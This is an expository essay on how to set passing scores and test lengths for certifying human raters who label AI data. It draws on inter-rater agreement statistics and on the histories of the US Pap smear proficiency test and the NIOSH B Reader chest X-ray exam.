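*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers sort ten items into two categories and agree on six, so their observed disagreement is 40%. Krippendorff calculates the expected disagreement from all 20 labels, 14 for one category and 6 for the other. Two labels drawn at random from these 20 differ 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 44.2% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442 = 0.095, which is barely above chance.

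Pooling the labels makes it easy to extend alpha to more raters. The calculation compares every pair of labels on the same item and ignores items with only one label, so it can handle a project where some items have three raters and others have five. It also works with ordered or numerical scales and corrects for small samples. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) recommends alpha as the standard measure for these reasons.

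Krippendorff (1992), in *Recent Developments in Reliability Analysis*, gives a reason for pooling the raters' labels. He argues that without a standard to compare the data with, no observer should be privileged, so the calculation must treat observers as interchangeable. Cohen's kappa instead uses each rater's own label rates, which raises the score of two raters whose rates differ. Artstein and Poesio compare this to an investor with two advisers, an optimist who usually recommends buying and a pessimist who usually recommends selling. They will rarely agree, so their advice as a whole is less reproducible, but when they do agree, the investor has more reason to trust them than two advisers who think alike.

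Artstein and Poesio conclude that alpha, or the similar coefficient pi, is the right measure of whether other people could reproduce the labels, but they add that the choice of coefficient rarely changes the result much. It took them a lot of experimenting to construct an example in which pi (0.7995) and kappa (0.8013) fall on opposite sides of a 0.80 cutoff.

Alpha is less suitable for deciding whether to admit one candidate. If a newcomer joins four incumbents, the group's alpha mostly reflects how well the incumbents agree with each other. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by combining alpha with a score for each person. Crowd workers read tweets and judged how long the writers would stay in a city. For each batch, the researchers estimated every worker's competence with a statistical model, discarded all the lowest scorer's labels, and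 recalculated alpha, repeating these steps until alpha reached 0.6. The final alpha averaged 0.68. Because the procedure stops only when alpha is high enough, this average is weak evidence that the task was clear.

### Where the usual cutoffs come from

People often interpret kappa using a scale from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). The scale calls a negative kappa "poor". From zero upwards, agreement is "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" beyond that. The paper illustrates a statistical method with data from two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who had sorted each other's patients into four classes from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients, for kappas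 of about 0.21 and 0.30.

Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and defended them only as useful benchmarks for discussing that example. They gave no reason why 0.61 should be good enough for any purpose. AgreeStat, the publisher of Gwet's handbook on agreement measures, offers the better defence that researchers who have long used kappa have found the scale useful. This supports using the words to describe results, but experience in other fields cannot show who is qualified to label unsafe outputs. The prevalence problem also affects the scale, so Rater B is "moderate" on the first test and "substantial" on the second.

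The scale's labels are also used inconsistently. *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives a slightly adapted version in which "good" replaces "substantial". Bland notes that the scale does not help much with what an assessment means clinically. Yu and colleagues, who also measured agreement between AI models, call kappas of 0.17 and 0.19 "moderate" but 0.30 and 0.33 "fair". They excluded the two "moderate" models because their values were below 0.2.

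The stricter cutoffs of 0.667 and 0.800 come from Krippendorff's work on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts for research. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook that when researchers look for a correlation between two hand-coded variables, the results "tend to be insignificant" if the reliability of the coding is below 0.8. This figure has a practical basis, unlike Landis and Koch's divisions, but that basis concerns studies that correlate hand-coded variables.

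According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff was very cautious in 1980 about drawing even tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8. These figures became conventional in computational linguistics after Carletta quoted them in 1996 while recommending chance-corrected measures to the field. Krippendorff later became stricter, calling even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* summarises his 2019 advice as aiming for 1.000, rejecting anything below 0.667, and in most cases treating 0.800 as reliable. The Bangla project's requirement of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but below Krippendorff's minimum.

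Reidsma and Carletta tested whether a kappa cutoff of 0.8 makes sense when the labels will train a model. They simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, added errors to imitate a human coder, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest. When the errors were random, the network performed better against the correct labels than against the coder's labels, even at quite low kappas. Then they made the simulated coder overuse one label. The network learned to overuse it too, so testing it on the coder's labels made it look more accurate than it was. If the true pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8.

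These simulations had five labels and a single input feature, so the exact turning points mean little for today's models. The general result is more persuasive, because a kappa value does not show whether errors are random or systematic. Reidsma and Carletta recommend looking for patterns in the disagreements. For an entry test, this could be as simple as checking whether a candidate's misses all involve the same kind of harm.

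Artstein and Poesio respond that agreement studies have a different purpose. A model might learn from labels that people cannot reproduce, but without reasonable agreement there is little evidence that the labels capture anything real. Both points can be true, and neither establishes a numerical cutoff. Artstein and Poesio call choosing an adequate level of agreement "little more than a black art".

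Researchers often skip this question. Klie and colleagues found that papers introducing text datasets frequently report an agreement value without interpreting it, and tend to calculate it from too few items. In a small sample, one item can change how the level of agreement is classified. In an example from *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022), removing one item moves alpha from the "substantial" range to 0.857.

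### Ordered scales

Percent agreement and ordinary kappa count every mismatch equally. This is a poor fit for scales such as the 0, 1 and 2 that POLLUX used, where giving a 1 instead of a 2 is presumably a smaller mistake than giving a 0. Cohen introduced weighted kappa in 1968 to allow for this. The tester assigns each pair of labels a weight, from 0 for a match up to the largest value for the worst mismatch, and calculates

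weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / expected weighted disagreement)

The weights can change the result a great deal. *Measurement in Health and Disease* has data from a family doctor and a health visitor who each rated the physical health of 366 patients as poor, fair, good or excellent. Ordinary kappa is 0.13. Weighted kappa is 0.23 if the weight is the number of steps between the two ratings, and 0.35 if it is the square of that number. Merging poor with fair, and good with excellent, gives an ordinary kappa of 0.31 for the same ratings.

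Cohen recommended that a committee of experts choose the weights. Bland doubts that this often happens and suspects that most people use whatever their software offers. For a certification test, the tester should at least choose the weights before seeing any candidates' results and publish them with the cutoff. The same choice arises with alpha, which can use any measure of distance between labels. Artstein and Poesio point out that when there is no natural distance, several defensible measures can produce different values of alpha from the same labels, which makes a fixed cutoff even harder to interpret.

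### Pairwise preferences

Tests of preference labels mostly avoid the prevalence problem. If raters must choose between two answers, and the tester shuffles which answer appears on the left, the left answer will be the reference label about half the time. The agreement expected by chance is then about 50%, even for a candidate who always chooses the left. Kappa becomes twice the agreement rate minus 1, so a cutoff of 75% agreement is equivalent to a kappa of 0.50, and 87% to 0.74. The tester can use whichever measure is easier to explain.

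This no longer works once raters can call a pair a tie. Suppose the reference prefers the left answer in 40 pairs, prefers the right answer in 40, and marks 20 as ties. A candidate who never uses "tie" matches the reference on 68 of the 80 decided pairs and splits the other 20 evenly between left and right. The candidate's score depends on how the tester treats those 20 pairs.

| Treatment of the 20 tied pairs | Percent agreement | Kappa |
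|---|---|---|
| Count them as misses | 68% | 0.47 |
| Give half credit | 78% | 0.56 (weighted) |
| Leave them out | 85% | 0.70 |

With a cutoff of 75%, this candidate fails under the first rule and passes under the other two. The half-credit rule treats a tie as halfway between the two preferences. Artstein and Poesio apply the same weights to a set of 100 utterances in which one category lies between two others, and chance-corrected agreement rises only from 0.80 to 0.82. The change is small because the weights lower the expected disagreement (from 0.60 to 0.49) as well as the observed disagreement (from 0.12 to 0.09).

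If the tester uses percent agreement, half credit also lets a candidate score 60% by calling all 100 pairs a tie without reading them. The same candidate's weighted kappa would be 0. The best rule probably depends on how the labels will be used. If the developer plans to discard ties before training a reward model, it makes sense to leave out the pairs that the reference marks as ties and to count a candidate's tie on any other pair as a miss. If ties will count as half a win in an evaluation, half credit matches that use more closely.

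Some tests also ask how much better the preferred answer is, for example on a four-point scale: left much better, left slightly better, right slightly better, right much better. A candidate who chooses "left slightly better" is one step from a reference label of "left much better" and one step from "right slightly better", so weights based on the number of steps treat these mismatches alike. But standard reward-model training uses only the direction of the preference, so the first mismatch changes nothing and the second reverses the training label. A tester selecting raters for that purpose should put most of the weight on direction.

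Rankings of several answers can also be scored either pair by pair or as a whole. If a candidate's ranking of four answers differs from the reference only in the order of two neighbours, the two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, or 83%, but do not match as a whole. A random ranking would agree with the reference on half the pairs on average, and would match the whole order one time in 24. A cutoff of 75% is therefore fairly mild if the tester counts pairs but very demanding if the tester counts whole rankings.

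## How high should the passing score be, and how many items are needed?

A cutoff should be low enough that most experts would pass and high enough that most unqualified candidates would fail. Whether any score can do both depends mainly on how many items the test has. A rater who is right 90% of the time and one who is right 70% of the time can easily both pass or both fail a ten-item test by luck, but they almost always get different results on a 100-item test.

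### Ways to set a cutoff

An organisation can take the top half of its applicants, or the best 20. This fills a fixed number of posts, but the standard depends on who applies, so someone who fails against strong applicants might have passed in another month. Yu and colleagues' practice of discarding the lowest scorer has the same weakness, because it removes someone however good the group is.

Licensing bodies more often base the cutoff on what a barely qualified person would score. In the Angoff method, experts estimate the chance that such a person would answer each item correctly, and the sum of these chances is the cutoff. Suppose a 50-item test has 30 clear items, where the experts expect 95% success, 15 harder ones at 75% and five borderline ones at 50%. The sum is 28.5 + 11.25 + 2.5 = 42.25, so candidates need 43. If the tester replaced ten clear items with borderline ones, the cutoff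 would drop to 38, whereas a flat 80% rule would require 40 on both tests.

But the result depends heavily on the procedure. In *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2018) had six professors set a cutoff for one 250-item exam in four ways. They defined a barely qualified person as someone one day into the job.

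| Method | What the panel does | Cutoff (out of 100) | Candidates who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angoff | Estimates the chance of success on each item | 71.3 | 63% |
| Ebel | Sorts items by difficulty and importance, then estimates success for each group | 62.2 | 80% |
| Bookmark | Marks the last item a barely qualified person would probably get right, in a list ordered by difficulty | 64.5 | 77% |
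| Hofstee | Names the highest and lowest acceptable cutoffs and failure rates, then compares them with real results | 62.0 | 80% |

Of 2,622 candidates, 438 would pass under Ebel or Hofstee and fail under Angoff. The Angoff cutoff was also above 70, the highest the same panel had called acceptable in the Hofstee exercise. Park and colleagues note that the examiners write items with the existing pass mark of 60 in mind, which may be why three of the methods gave cutoffs close to 60. They recommend setting the cutoff with Ebel, or with a version of Angoff in which the panel sees how real candidates did, and then using Hofstee as a check. A company that certifies raters could do this in an afternoon with the gold items it already has.

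### The expert ceiling

Another check is to have experts take the test. If they match the reference labels 80% of the time, a cutoff of 85% will reject most of the experts the organisation trusts. The rate at which experts agree with one another is called the expert ceiling, and measurements from 2026 show how much it varies between tasks.

The passing score can be close to perfect. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people separately judged whether AI responses to harmful requests were unsafe and agreed on 182 of 183, a kappa of 0.963. A cutoff of 95% would be reasonable for that task.

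Agreement between human judges can also be so low that no cutoff makes sense. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) had two people judge whether later astronomy papers had answered research questions generated by AI systems and simpler methods. Their kappa over 90 items was 0.17. Leading AI models agreed with one another at 0.60 on the same task, so someone who checked only the models would have thought the labels far more reliable than they were. Mao attributes the low human agreement to the categories, not the judges, and recommends measuring agreement between people before scoring humans or AI against such labels.

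*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured a ceiling between these extremes. Its benchmark tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four scorers, who worked separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

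At first the researchers agreed about which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% across all the revised judgements. But when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, the other pair agreed 68% of the time. When that researcher's scores also differed by at least two points, agreement reached 83%, but only 18 of the 58 preference pairs met both conditions.

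The final benchmark has 92 pairs, most of which compare proposals written for different prompts, and Baig and colleagues estimate that experts agree with its labels 77% of the time. Often no single outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they drew one score for each proposal at random from the researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the label, and checked which proposal scored higher. The more usual method, which uses only pairs where the same outside researcher scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 of the 92. An expert who agrees with the labels 77% of the time would have only about a one-in-four chance of scoring 80% or more on all 92 pairs, though a tester who relied on the 83% figure might think an 80% cutoff generous.

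Recordings of the discussions show that one researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of cases and that both found the text confusing in another 6%. Clearer items would help with those disagreements, but not with the 23% that came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, or the 21% that came from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility.

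The ceiling on agreement can also vary within a single test. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, pairs of raters agreed on more than 90% of comments about clear-cut topics and on 56% to 69% of comments about contested topics. A single cutoff for the whole test would then depend largely on how many contested items the tester happened to include.

The ceiling is a guide to how much agreement an organisation can reasonably demand, but a very good candidate can legitimately score above it. If two experts are each right 87% of the time on yes-or-no items and make their mistakes independently, they agree on about 77% of items. Someone who is always right would agree with either of them 87% of the time.

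### The chance of passing

Suppose a candidate gives the reference label with probability p on every item, independently of the others. The chance of getting at least c of n items right comes from the binomial distribution:

P(pass) = Σ (from k = c to n) C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The table applies the formula to a common short test, to the 31-question test that Meta used for Llama 2, and to two longer tests with an 80% cutoff.

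| Candidate's true agreement rate | 8 of 10 | 27 of 31 | 80 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38% | 2% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 53% | 8% | 15% | 6% |
| 80% | 68% | 23% | 56% | 54% |
| 85% | 82% | 49% | 93% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 81% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The ten-item test passes more than a third of raters who are right only 70% of the time. Meta's test fails nearly all of them, but it also fails about one in five raters who are right 90% of the time. With 100 items, a tester can keep both kinds of error low. Going from 100 to 200 items mainly improves decisions about candidates near the cutoff, and even then a candidate whose true rate is exactly 80% passes about half the time. No practical number of items would change that, and it probably matters little whether such a candidate passes.

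Retakes make short tests much weaker. With three attempts at different sets of ten items, the 70% rater passes 76% of the time without getting any better at the task. On the 100-item test, three attempts raise that rater's chance from just under 2% to about 5%. An organisation that allows retakes should therefore choose its cutoff based on the chance of passing at least once in all the allowed attempts.

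Real items differ in difficulty and are not fully independent. If a 100-item test has ten versions of each of ten cases, a candidate who misunderstands one case may lose ten points, so the test is not much more informative than one with ten items.

### Costs and the mix of applicants

The number of unqualified people who pass also depends on who applies. Suppose qualified raters are right 90% of the time and unqualified ones 70%. If 50 of 100 applicants are qualified, the 8-of-10 test passes about 46 of them and 19 unqualified people, so 29% of those certified are unqualified. If only 20 applicants are qualified, it passes about 19 of them and 31 unqualified people, so 62% of those certified are unqualified. Requiring 80 of 100 correct answers would lower that 62% to 6%.

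In *SafeTutors*, 24 of the 33 recruits passed under the 8-of-10 rule. That is about the number to expect if 63% of the recruits were right 90% of the time and the rest were right 70% of the time. In that case, roughly five of the 24 were unqualified. The true mix could be quite different, and it can't be determined from the result of a ten-item test.

For the same two kinds of rater, an organisation can work out a cutoff from its costs. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the candidate is qualified by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and each mistake divides them by three. Over ten items, a score of ten multiplies the odds by 12.3 and a score of nine by 3.2. A score of eight multiplies them by 0.83, so it is slight evidence against the candidate, although the usual rule counts it as a pass.

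The organisation should pass a candidate when the final odds that they are qualified exceed the harm of a false pass divided by the harm of a false fail. If half the applicants are qualified and the two mistakes are equally harmful, the cutoff should be nine out of ten. If a false pass is five times as harmful, the cutoff should be ten. If a false pass is 20 times as harmful, even a perfect score on ten items is not enough, and the organisation needs a longer test. A false pass probably does little harm if a second rater checks every label, and a lot of harm if one person's labels go straight into a safety filter's test set.

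### Confidence bounds and sequential tests

A tester can calculate a lower confidence bound, which estimates how low the candidate's true agreement rate might plausibly be. The candidate passes only if this bound, rather than the score itself, is at or above the standard. For a standard of 80% and 95% confidence, the passing score is one that a candidate whose true rate is 80% would reach no more than 5% of the time.

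| Items | Score needed | Chance that a 90% rater passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No score is enough | 0% |
| 14 | 14 | 23% |
| 31 | 29 | 39% |
| 100 | 87 | 88% |
| 200 | 170 | 99% |

Ten items are too few because a rater who is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of getting all ten right. The rule requires candidates to prove they are accurate enough, which suits work where passing an unqualified rater would do serious harm. It also gives the tester a reason to write more items, since a short test would reject most good candidates.

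Testers could stop a test once a candidate can no longer pass. On Meta's 31-question test, that happens at the fifth mistake, which a candidate who is right 70% of the time makes after about 17 questions on average.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a more efficient method in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. To separate 90% raters from 80% raters, the tester starts with a ratio of 1. Each correct answer multiplies it by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and each mistake halves it. The candidate passes when the ratio reaches 19 and fails when it falls to 1/19, which keeps both kinds of error near 5%. Starting from 1, 25 correct answers in a row are enough to pass, and five mistakes in a row are enough to fail.

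A fixed test with the same error rates needs about 135 items. The sequential test needs roughly 60 to 75 on average for raters at either level, and a little over 100 for those in between. A few people will need many more, so testers usually set a maximum. They also need a large stock of gold items, because candidates who receive the same items in the same order can share the answers.

### The US cervical cytology test

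The US test for people who read Pap smears, the slides used to screen for cervical cancer, has one of the longest public records of any short certification test. Cytotechnologists usually examine the slides first and mark abnormal cells, and pathologists make the final diagnosis. Some pathologists do both jobs themselves.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency responsible for the test, describes the test's history in *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009). In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that careless laboratories were missing cancers, and the next year Congress ordered regular tests of the people who read the slides. The agency first proposed 20 slides twice a year with an 80% cutoff. After receiving about 900 letters of comment, it settled in 1992 on ten slides once a year with a 90%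 cutoff. Maryland began testing in 1995, but nobody assembled enough suitable slides for a national test until 2005.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cytology; gynecologic examinations*, at least three pathologists must agree unanimously on each slide's reference label, and a biopsy must confirm any label of precancer or cancer. Every set must include at least one slide from each of four categories. The table gives the points for each answer, with the pathologist's first where the two professions get different points.

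| Reference label | "Unsatisfactory" | "Negative" | "Low-grade" | "High-grade" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfactory (unreadable slide) | 10 | 0 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 5 |
| Negative (normal or benign) | 5 | 10 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 5 |
| Low-grade lesion | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 / 10 |
| High-grade lesion or cancer | 0 | −5 | 5 / 10 | 10 |

Someone who calls one high-grade slide negative and gets the other nine right scores 90 − 5 = 85 and fails. The scoring gives extra weight to missed cancers, much as a separate cutoff for sensitivity would. It also rewards caution, because a cytotechnologist who can't decide whether a slide is negative or high-grade loses at most five points by calling it high-grade but could lose 15 by calling it negative. Even calling it "unsatisfactory" is safer than calling it negative, since nine correct answers and a zero make 90, which passes.

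Anyone who fails takes another ten-slide test within 45 days. After a second failure, the laboratory must train the person and have a colleague re-examine all their slides, and the next test has 20 slides. After a third, the person must stop reading patients' slides, complete 35 hours of education and pass another 20-slide test. In 2005, 1,177 of 12,831 people failed the first test, 110 failed the second and about ten failed the third.

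Pass rates on the first test then rose, according to CMS's *Cytology Proficiency Test Results* and CMS's *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics*.

| Year | Everyone | Cytotechnologists | Pathologists with a cytotechnologist | Pathologists without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 91% | 93% | 90% | 67% |
| 2010 | 97% | 97% | 97% | 92% |
| 2025 | 97% | 97% | 97% | 84% |

Better reading may explain part of the rise, but CMS notes that people also do better once they know the format. The providers and the slides also changed after the first year. The last column is the most informative, because testing each laboratory as a whole would probably have hidden the difference. That column covered only 183 people in 2025, so its figures vary from year to year.

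*Gynecologic cytology proficiency testing failures* (2011) examined 37,029 first attempts in a College of American Pathologists programme. Among cytotechnologists, 76% of failures were automatic because they had called a high-grade slide negative. Pathologists who worked alone failed more often because they called benign slides abnormal. Pathologists get no partial credit for that mistake, and more of those working alone would have passed under the cytotechnologists' scoring.

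The profession objected to nearly every part of the test. Birdsong, Howell and colleagues (2006), writing for a consortium of professional bodies in *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations*, argued that there was no evidence that skills fade within a year, and that testing every five years would be enough for most people. They pointed out that readers normally consult colleagues about doubtful slides, and that many laboratories had adopted computer-assisted screening, which the test did not account for. Doctors had also begun to send patients with low-grade and high-grade results for the same examination, so deducting five points when a pathologist confused the two seemed excessive.

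They also wanted a missed high-grade slide to score 0 instead of −5. Someone could then miss the only cancer in the set, answer the other nine slides correctly, and still pass with 90. This part of their case is less convincing, especially coming from organisations whose members had to take the test. In response to calls to test laboratories instead of individuals, CMS said its inspections were still finding significant misdiagnoses. The House of Representatives twice passed bills to suspend or replace the test, but the Senate did not act on them.

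In 2006 a representative of New York State, which had its own testing programme, told federal advisers that ten slides were too few to separate competent readers from incompetent ones. New York proposed an initial test of 40 to 60 slides, followed by tests every five to ten years. Its representative considered passing an incompetent reader worse than failing a competent one, because a competent reader who fails will probably pass the retest, while an incompetent reader who passes keeps reading patients' slides until the next test. The advisers also noticed that people could guess by elimination, since they knew that each set of ten contained all four categories.

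In 2009 CMS proposed testing readers on 20 slides every two years and ending the automatic failure. If each slide is scored right or wrong and the cutoff is 90%, a reader who is right 80% of the time passes a 10-slide test 38% of the time, a 20-slide test 21% of the time and a 40-slide test 8% of the time. For a reader who is right 90% of the time, the chance of passing also falls, from 74% to 68% to 63%. Longer tests can't help readers whose accuracy is exactly at the cutoff. If a competent reader is right 90% of the time, the cutoff should be below 90%.

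### Field validation

Birdsong and colleagues also objected that agreement among three experts on a slide does not guarantee that other competent people will give the same answer. In a workshop they cite, 92% and 94% of participants gave the reference label for two low-grade slides, but only 67% gave it for a third. One of two equally skilled people could therefore pass and the other fail because they got different slides.

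Their remedy was field validation, in which the organiser first sends each slide to ordinary practitioners and uses it for certification only if enough of them give the reference label. In one programme, a slide needed at least 20 responses, 90% of them in the right broad group.

In *Measuring the significance of field validation in the College of American Pathologists*, Renshaw, Wang and colleagues examined more than 10,000 slides that three experts had approved between 1989 and 2004. 19% of the conventional smears and 15% of the slides made by a newer liquid-based method failed this trial. Among the conventional smears, the failure rate was 4.5% for squamous cell cancer, 9% for high-grade lesions, 32% for low-grade lesions and 52% for unsatisfactory slides.

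*The potential for failure in gynecologic regulatory proficiency testing* (2006) used results from more than 15,000 participants. Participants called high-grade conventional smears negative 5.3% of the time when only experts had approved the slide, and 1.2% of the time when it had also passed field validation. Since one such answer meant failure, about four people in every hundred would have failed because the organiser included a single slide that had not been field validated.

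But field validation also makes a test easier, because it removes the slides that people are most likely to get wrong. Some of those have a bad reference label or too few abnormal cells. Others may show biopsy-confirmed lesions that many practitioners miss, and a patient would want her reader to have passed a test that included them. If every slide were equally difficult and scored as right or wrong, a 97% pass rate would mean that the average participant got about 97% of slides right. Harder slides produce far less agreement. In *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, an audit of Polish screening slides that preceded diagnoses of cervical cancer, pairs of expert auditors agreed on only 51% to 64% of the slides.

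A test also needs more items if they are easy. Suppose qualified readers get 98% of easy items and 80% of hard items right, while unqualified readers get 93% and 60%. To keep false passes and false fails at 5% each, a tester would need around 190 easy items but only about 60 hard ones. This assumes that the reference labels for the hard items are correct, but those labels are the most likely to be wrong.

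Field validation is still the right policy for a ten-item test with a 90% cutoff, where one bad item can lead to someone losing their job. With a longer test, the tester can do better by keeping hard items whose labels are supported by something other than expert opinion, such as a biopsy or a checkable answer, and using the Angoff method to lower the cutoff accordingly. Items without such support can go in a separate, unscored section where candidates explain their answers. An organisation that drops disputed items should at least publish how many it dropped and from which categories. If it removes half the borderline self-harm cases from a safety test, a score of 95% is weak evidence of how a rater will handle such cases.

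## How do radiology programmes certify readers?

Since 1976 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) has tested doctors who read the chest X-rays of miners and other workers exposed to dust. Those who pass become B Readers, whose readings are used in health checks, research and compensation claims. Their exam resembles the tests for AI raters more closely than the exam for Pap smear readers does, because its reference labels rest on expert opinion alone. In *Proficiency, Procedures, and "B" Readers' Classifications of Radiographs for Pneumoconiosis*, Attfield and Petsonk (2004) write that no gold standard exists for these readings in any setting. Breast screening schemes, by contrast, can check readings against biopsy results.

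### Why NIOSH introduced an exam

In 1969 Congress gave underground coal miners the right to free chest X-rays to detect black lung, a disease in which inhaled coal dust damages the lungs. Miners with certain grades of the disease could transfer to less dusty jobs, and those with the advanced form could apply for disability benefits. Doctors graded the small spots on each film, called small opacities, from 0 (healthy) to 3.

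*Observations on the Results of Multiple Readings of Chest Films* (Felson, Morgan and colleagues, 1973) analysed the films of 55,730 miners. A local doctor read each film first. These doctors had qualified by attending a two-day seminar or by sending in six correctly graded films. One of 24 radiologists with long experience of dust diseases then read the film. If the two readers disagreed about the main grade, a third reader decided.

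The first two readers agreed on 74% of the films, mainly because most lungs looked healthy to both. On the roughly 17,000 films where at least one saw disease, they gave the same grade only 17.7% of the time. The local doctors saw disease in 27% of miners and the radiologists in 13%. The published counts give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.27.

Agreement rises to 96% if neighbouring grades count as a match, which Felson and colleagues found somewhat reassuring. But this rule treats grade 0 (a healthy lung) and grade 1 (early disease) as the same answer.

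Experienced readers also disagreed. Felson and colleagues cite earlier work in which four experts differed on 19% to 33% of positive readings, and they admit that the third reader's verdict was not necessarily right. They also blame poor films and the lack of standard examples for comparison, which no exam would fix. But many readers clearly did not know the grading system. NIOSH paid Johns Hopkins University to develop an exam, and a task force of the American College of Radiology (ACR), the US radiologists' professional body, validated it.

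### How the old exam worked

Candidates for B Reader certification graded 125 films in six hours and needed 50 points out of 100. *The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health B Reader Certification Program* (Halldin, Hale and colleagues, 2019) reports the average scores from 1987 to 2018. *The 60-Film Set with 8-index for Examining Physicians' Proficiency* (Zhou, Kusaka and colleagues, 2012) gives the formulas. In the table, FP and FN are the percentages of false positives and false negatives. Grades are on a finer 12-step version of the scale for small opacities, and the panel's grade for each film is the average of ten experts' grades.

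| Part of the exam | Maximum | Formula | Average, passed | Average, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small opacities present or absent | 20 | 20 − 0.4 × (FP + FN) | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| Over- or under-reading | 10 | 10 × (1 − gap between the candidate's and the panel's average grade) | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| Inconsistency | 30 | 30 × (1.8 − standard deviation of the differences from the panel) | 19.2 | 10.0 |
| Large opacities | 20 | 20 − 0.4 × (FP + FN) | 9.6 | 5.3 |
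| Abnormalities of the lung lining | 10 | 10 − 0.2 × (FP + FN) | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Other abnormalities | 10 | – | 7.4 | 5.8 |

The second and third parts are the most unusual. Suppose one candidate grades every film exactly one step above the panel. The differences never vary, so the candidate gets all 30 points for consistency but none for over- or under-reading. Another candidate is one step too high on half the films and one step too low on the other half. The differences average zero, which earns 10 points, but their standard deviation is 1, which reduces the consistency score to 24. Percent agreement would be zero for both. The separate scores show that the first candidate needs to adjust their standard and that the second is erratic, which is harder to correct.

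A score of 50 points does not mean 50% agreement. For example, the average score of 10.8 on the first part corresponds to false positives and false negatives that add up to 23 percentage points. Candidates could also make up for a low score on one part with points from the others. Those who passed averaged only 2.4 points out of 10 on the lung lining, where asbestos often leaves marks. The 50-film renewal exam gave this part 20 points.

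Between 1987 and 2018, candidates passed 40.4% of the initial exams and 82.6% of the renewal exams. The gap is unsurprising because everyone who took the renewal exam had already passed the initial one. The median score on the initial exam was 44.3. Judging by the published averages and spreads, roughly a quarter of candidates scored within five points of the cutoff, so a few films could have decided whether many of them passed.

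People who failed could try again, and NIOSH shortened the wait over time. It was a year according to an early NIOSH pamphlet, six months according to its 2008 web page *Chest Radiography*, and 90 days by the time of Halldin and colleagues' report.

Candidates who failed had about twice as many false positives as those who passed, but both groups had about the same share of false negatives, around 7%. The exam therefore mostly excluded people who saw more disease than the panel did, as local doctors had tended to do in the 1970s. It was much less informative about who would miss disease. A test can reject most of its candidates without separating them on the error that matters most, so developers who worry mainly about raters overlooking unsafe outputs should check for this pattern.

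### The present exam

NIOSH introduced a new exam in February 2020. According to ACR, a task force that included radiologists, lung doctors and a specialist in test design spent three and a half years on the exam and its study materials. As NIOSH describes it, candidates have four hours to classify 72 digital images and 20 minutes for multiple-choice questions. There are five domains:

- knowledge of the classification system
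- image quality
- small opacities
- large opacities
- abnormalities of the lung lining

US candidates must pass all five domains, so strength in one no longer makes up for weakness in another. The reference labels come from experts in the classification system, and many answers close to theirs earn partial credit. An image may count towards only some domains, so examiners can use an X-ray with a clear abnormality of the lung lining even if its small opacities are debatable.

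Separate pass marks prevent a repeat of the 2.4 out of 10, but they also make a good candidate more likely to fail. Someone with a 93% chance of passing each of the five domains has only a 70% chance of passing them all, if the results are independent. Each domain therefore needs to be important enough to justify failing a candidate. Image quality is the most disputed domain. NIOSH includes it because the experts consider it a crucial part of the job. 88% of applicants pass it at the first attempt. B Readers changed this domain after a review of concerns in 2022.

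*Development of an updated B Reader Certification Examination* (2019) describes NIOSH's method for choosing the new pass mark. Up to 50 volunteers would take the old exam in the morning and the new one in the afternoon. NIOSH would then try several ways of weighting the answers and choose one that certified a similar share of people while still requiring minimum competence. This is a sensible way to keep a standard steady when the test changes, though it doesn't show that the old standard was right. An AI developer could do the same after revising its gold items.

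The plan also allowed NIOSH to change or remove parts that did not separate passing from failing candidates, such as a section that everyone failed. Removing such a section makes sense for ranking candidates, but it would be a mistake if everyone failed because the whole profession lacked a necessary skill.

Laney, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Efforts to Enhance Participation*, a letter to the medical journal *Chest*, report that 226 US physicians have taken the new exam and 69% passed at the first attempt. That is well above the old 40.4%, but the new exam may not be easier, because B Readers now take the same exam to renew their certificates. If about two-thirds of the 226 were renewing, the old pass rates would also have produced 69%.

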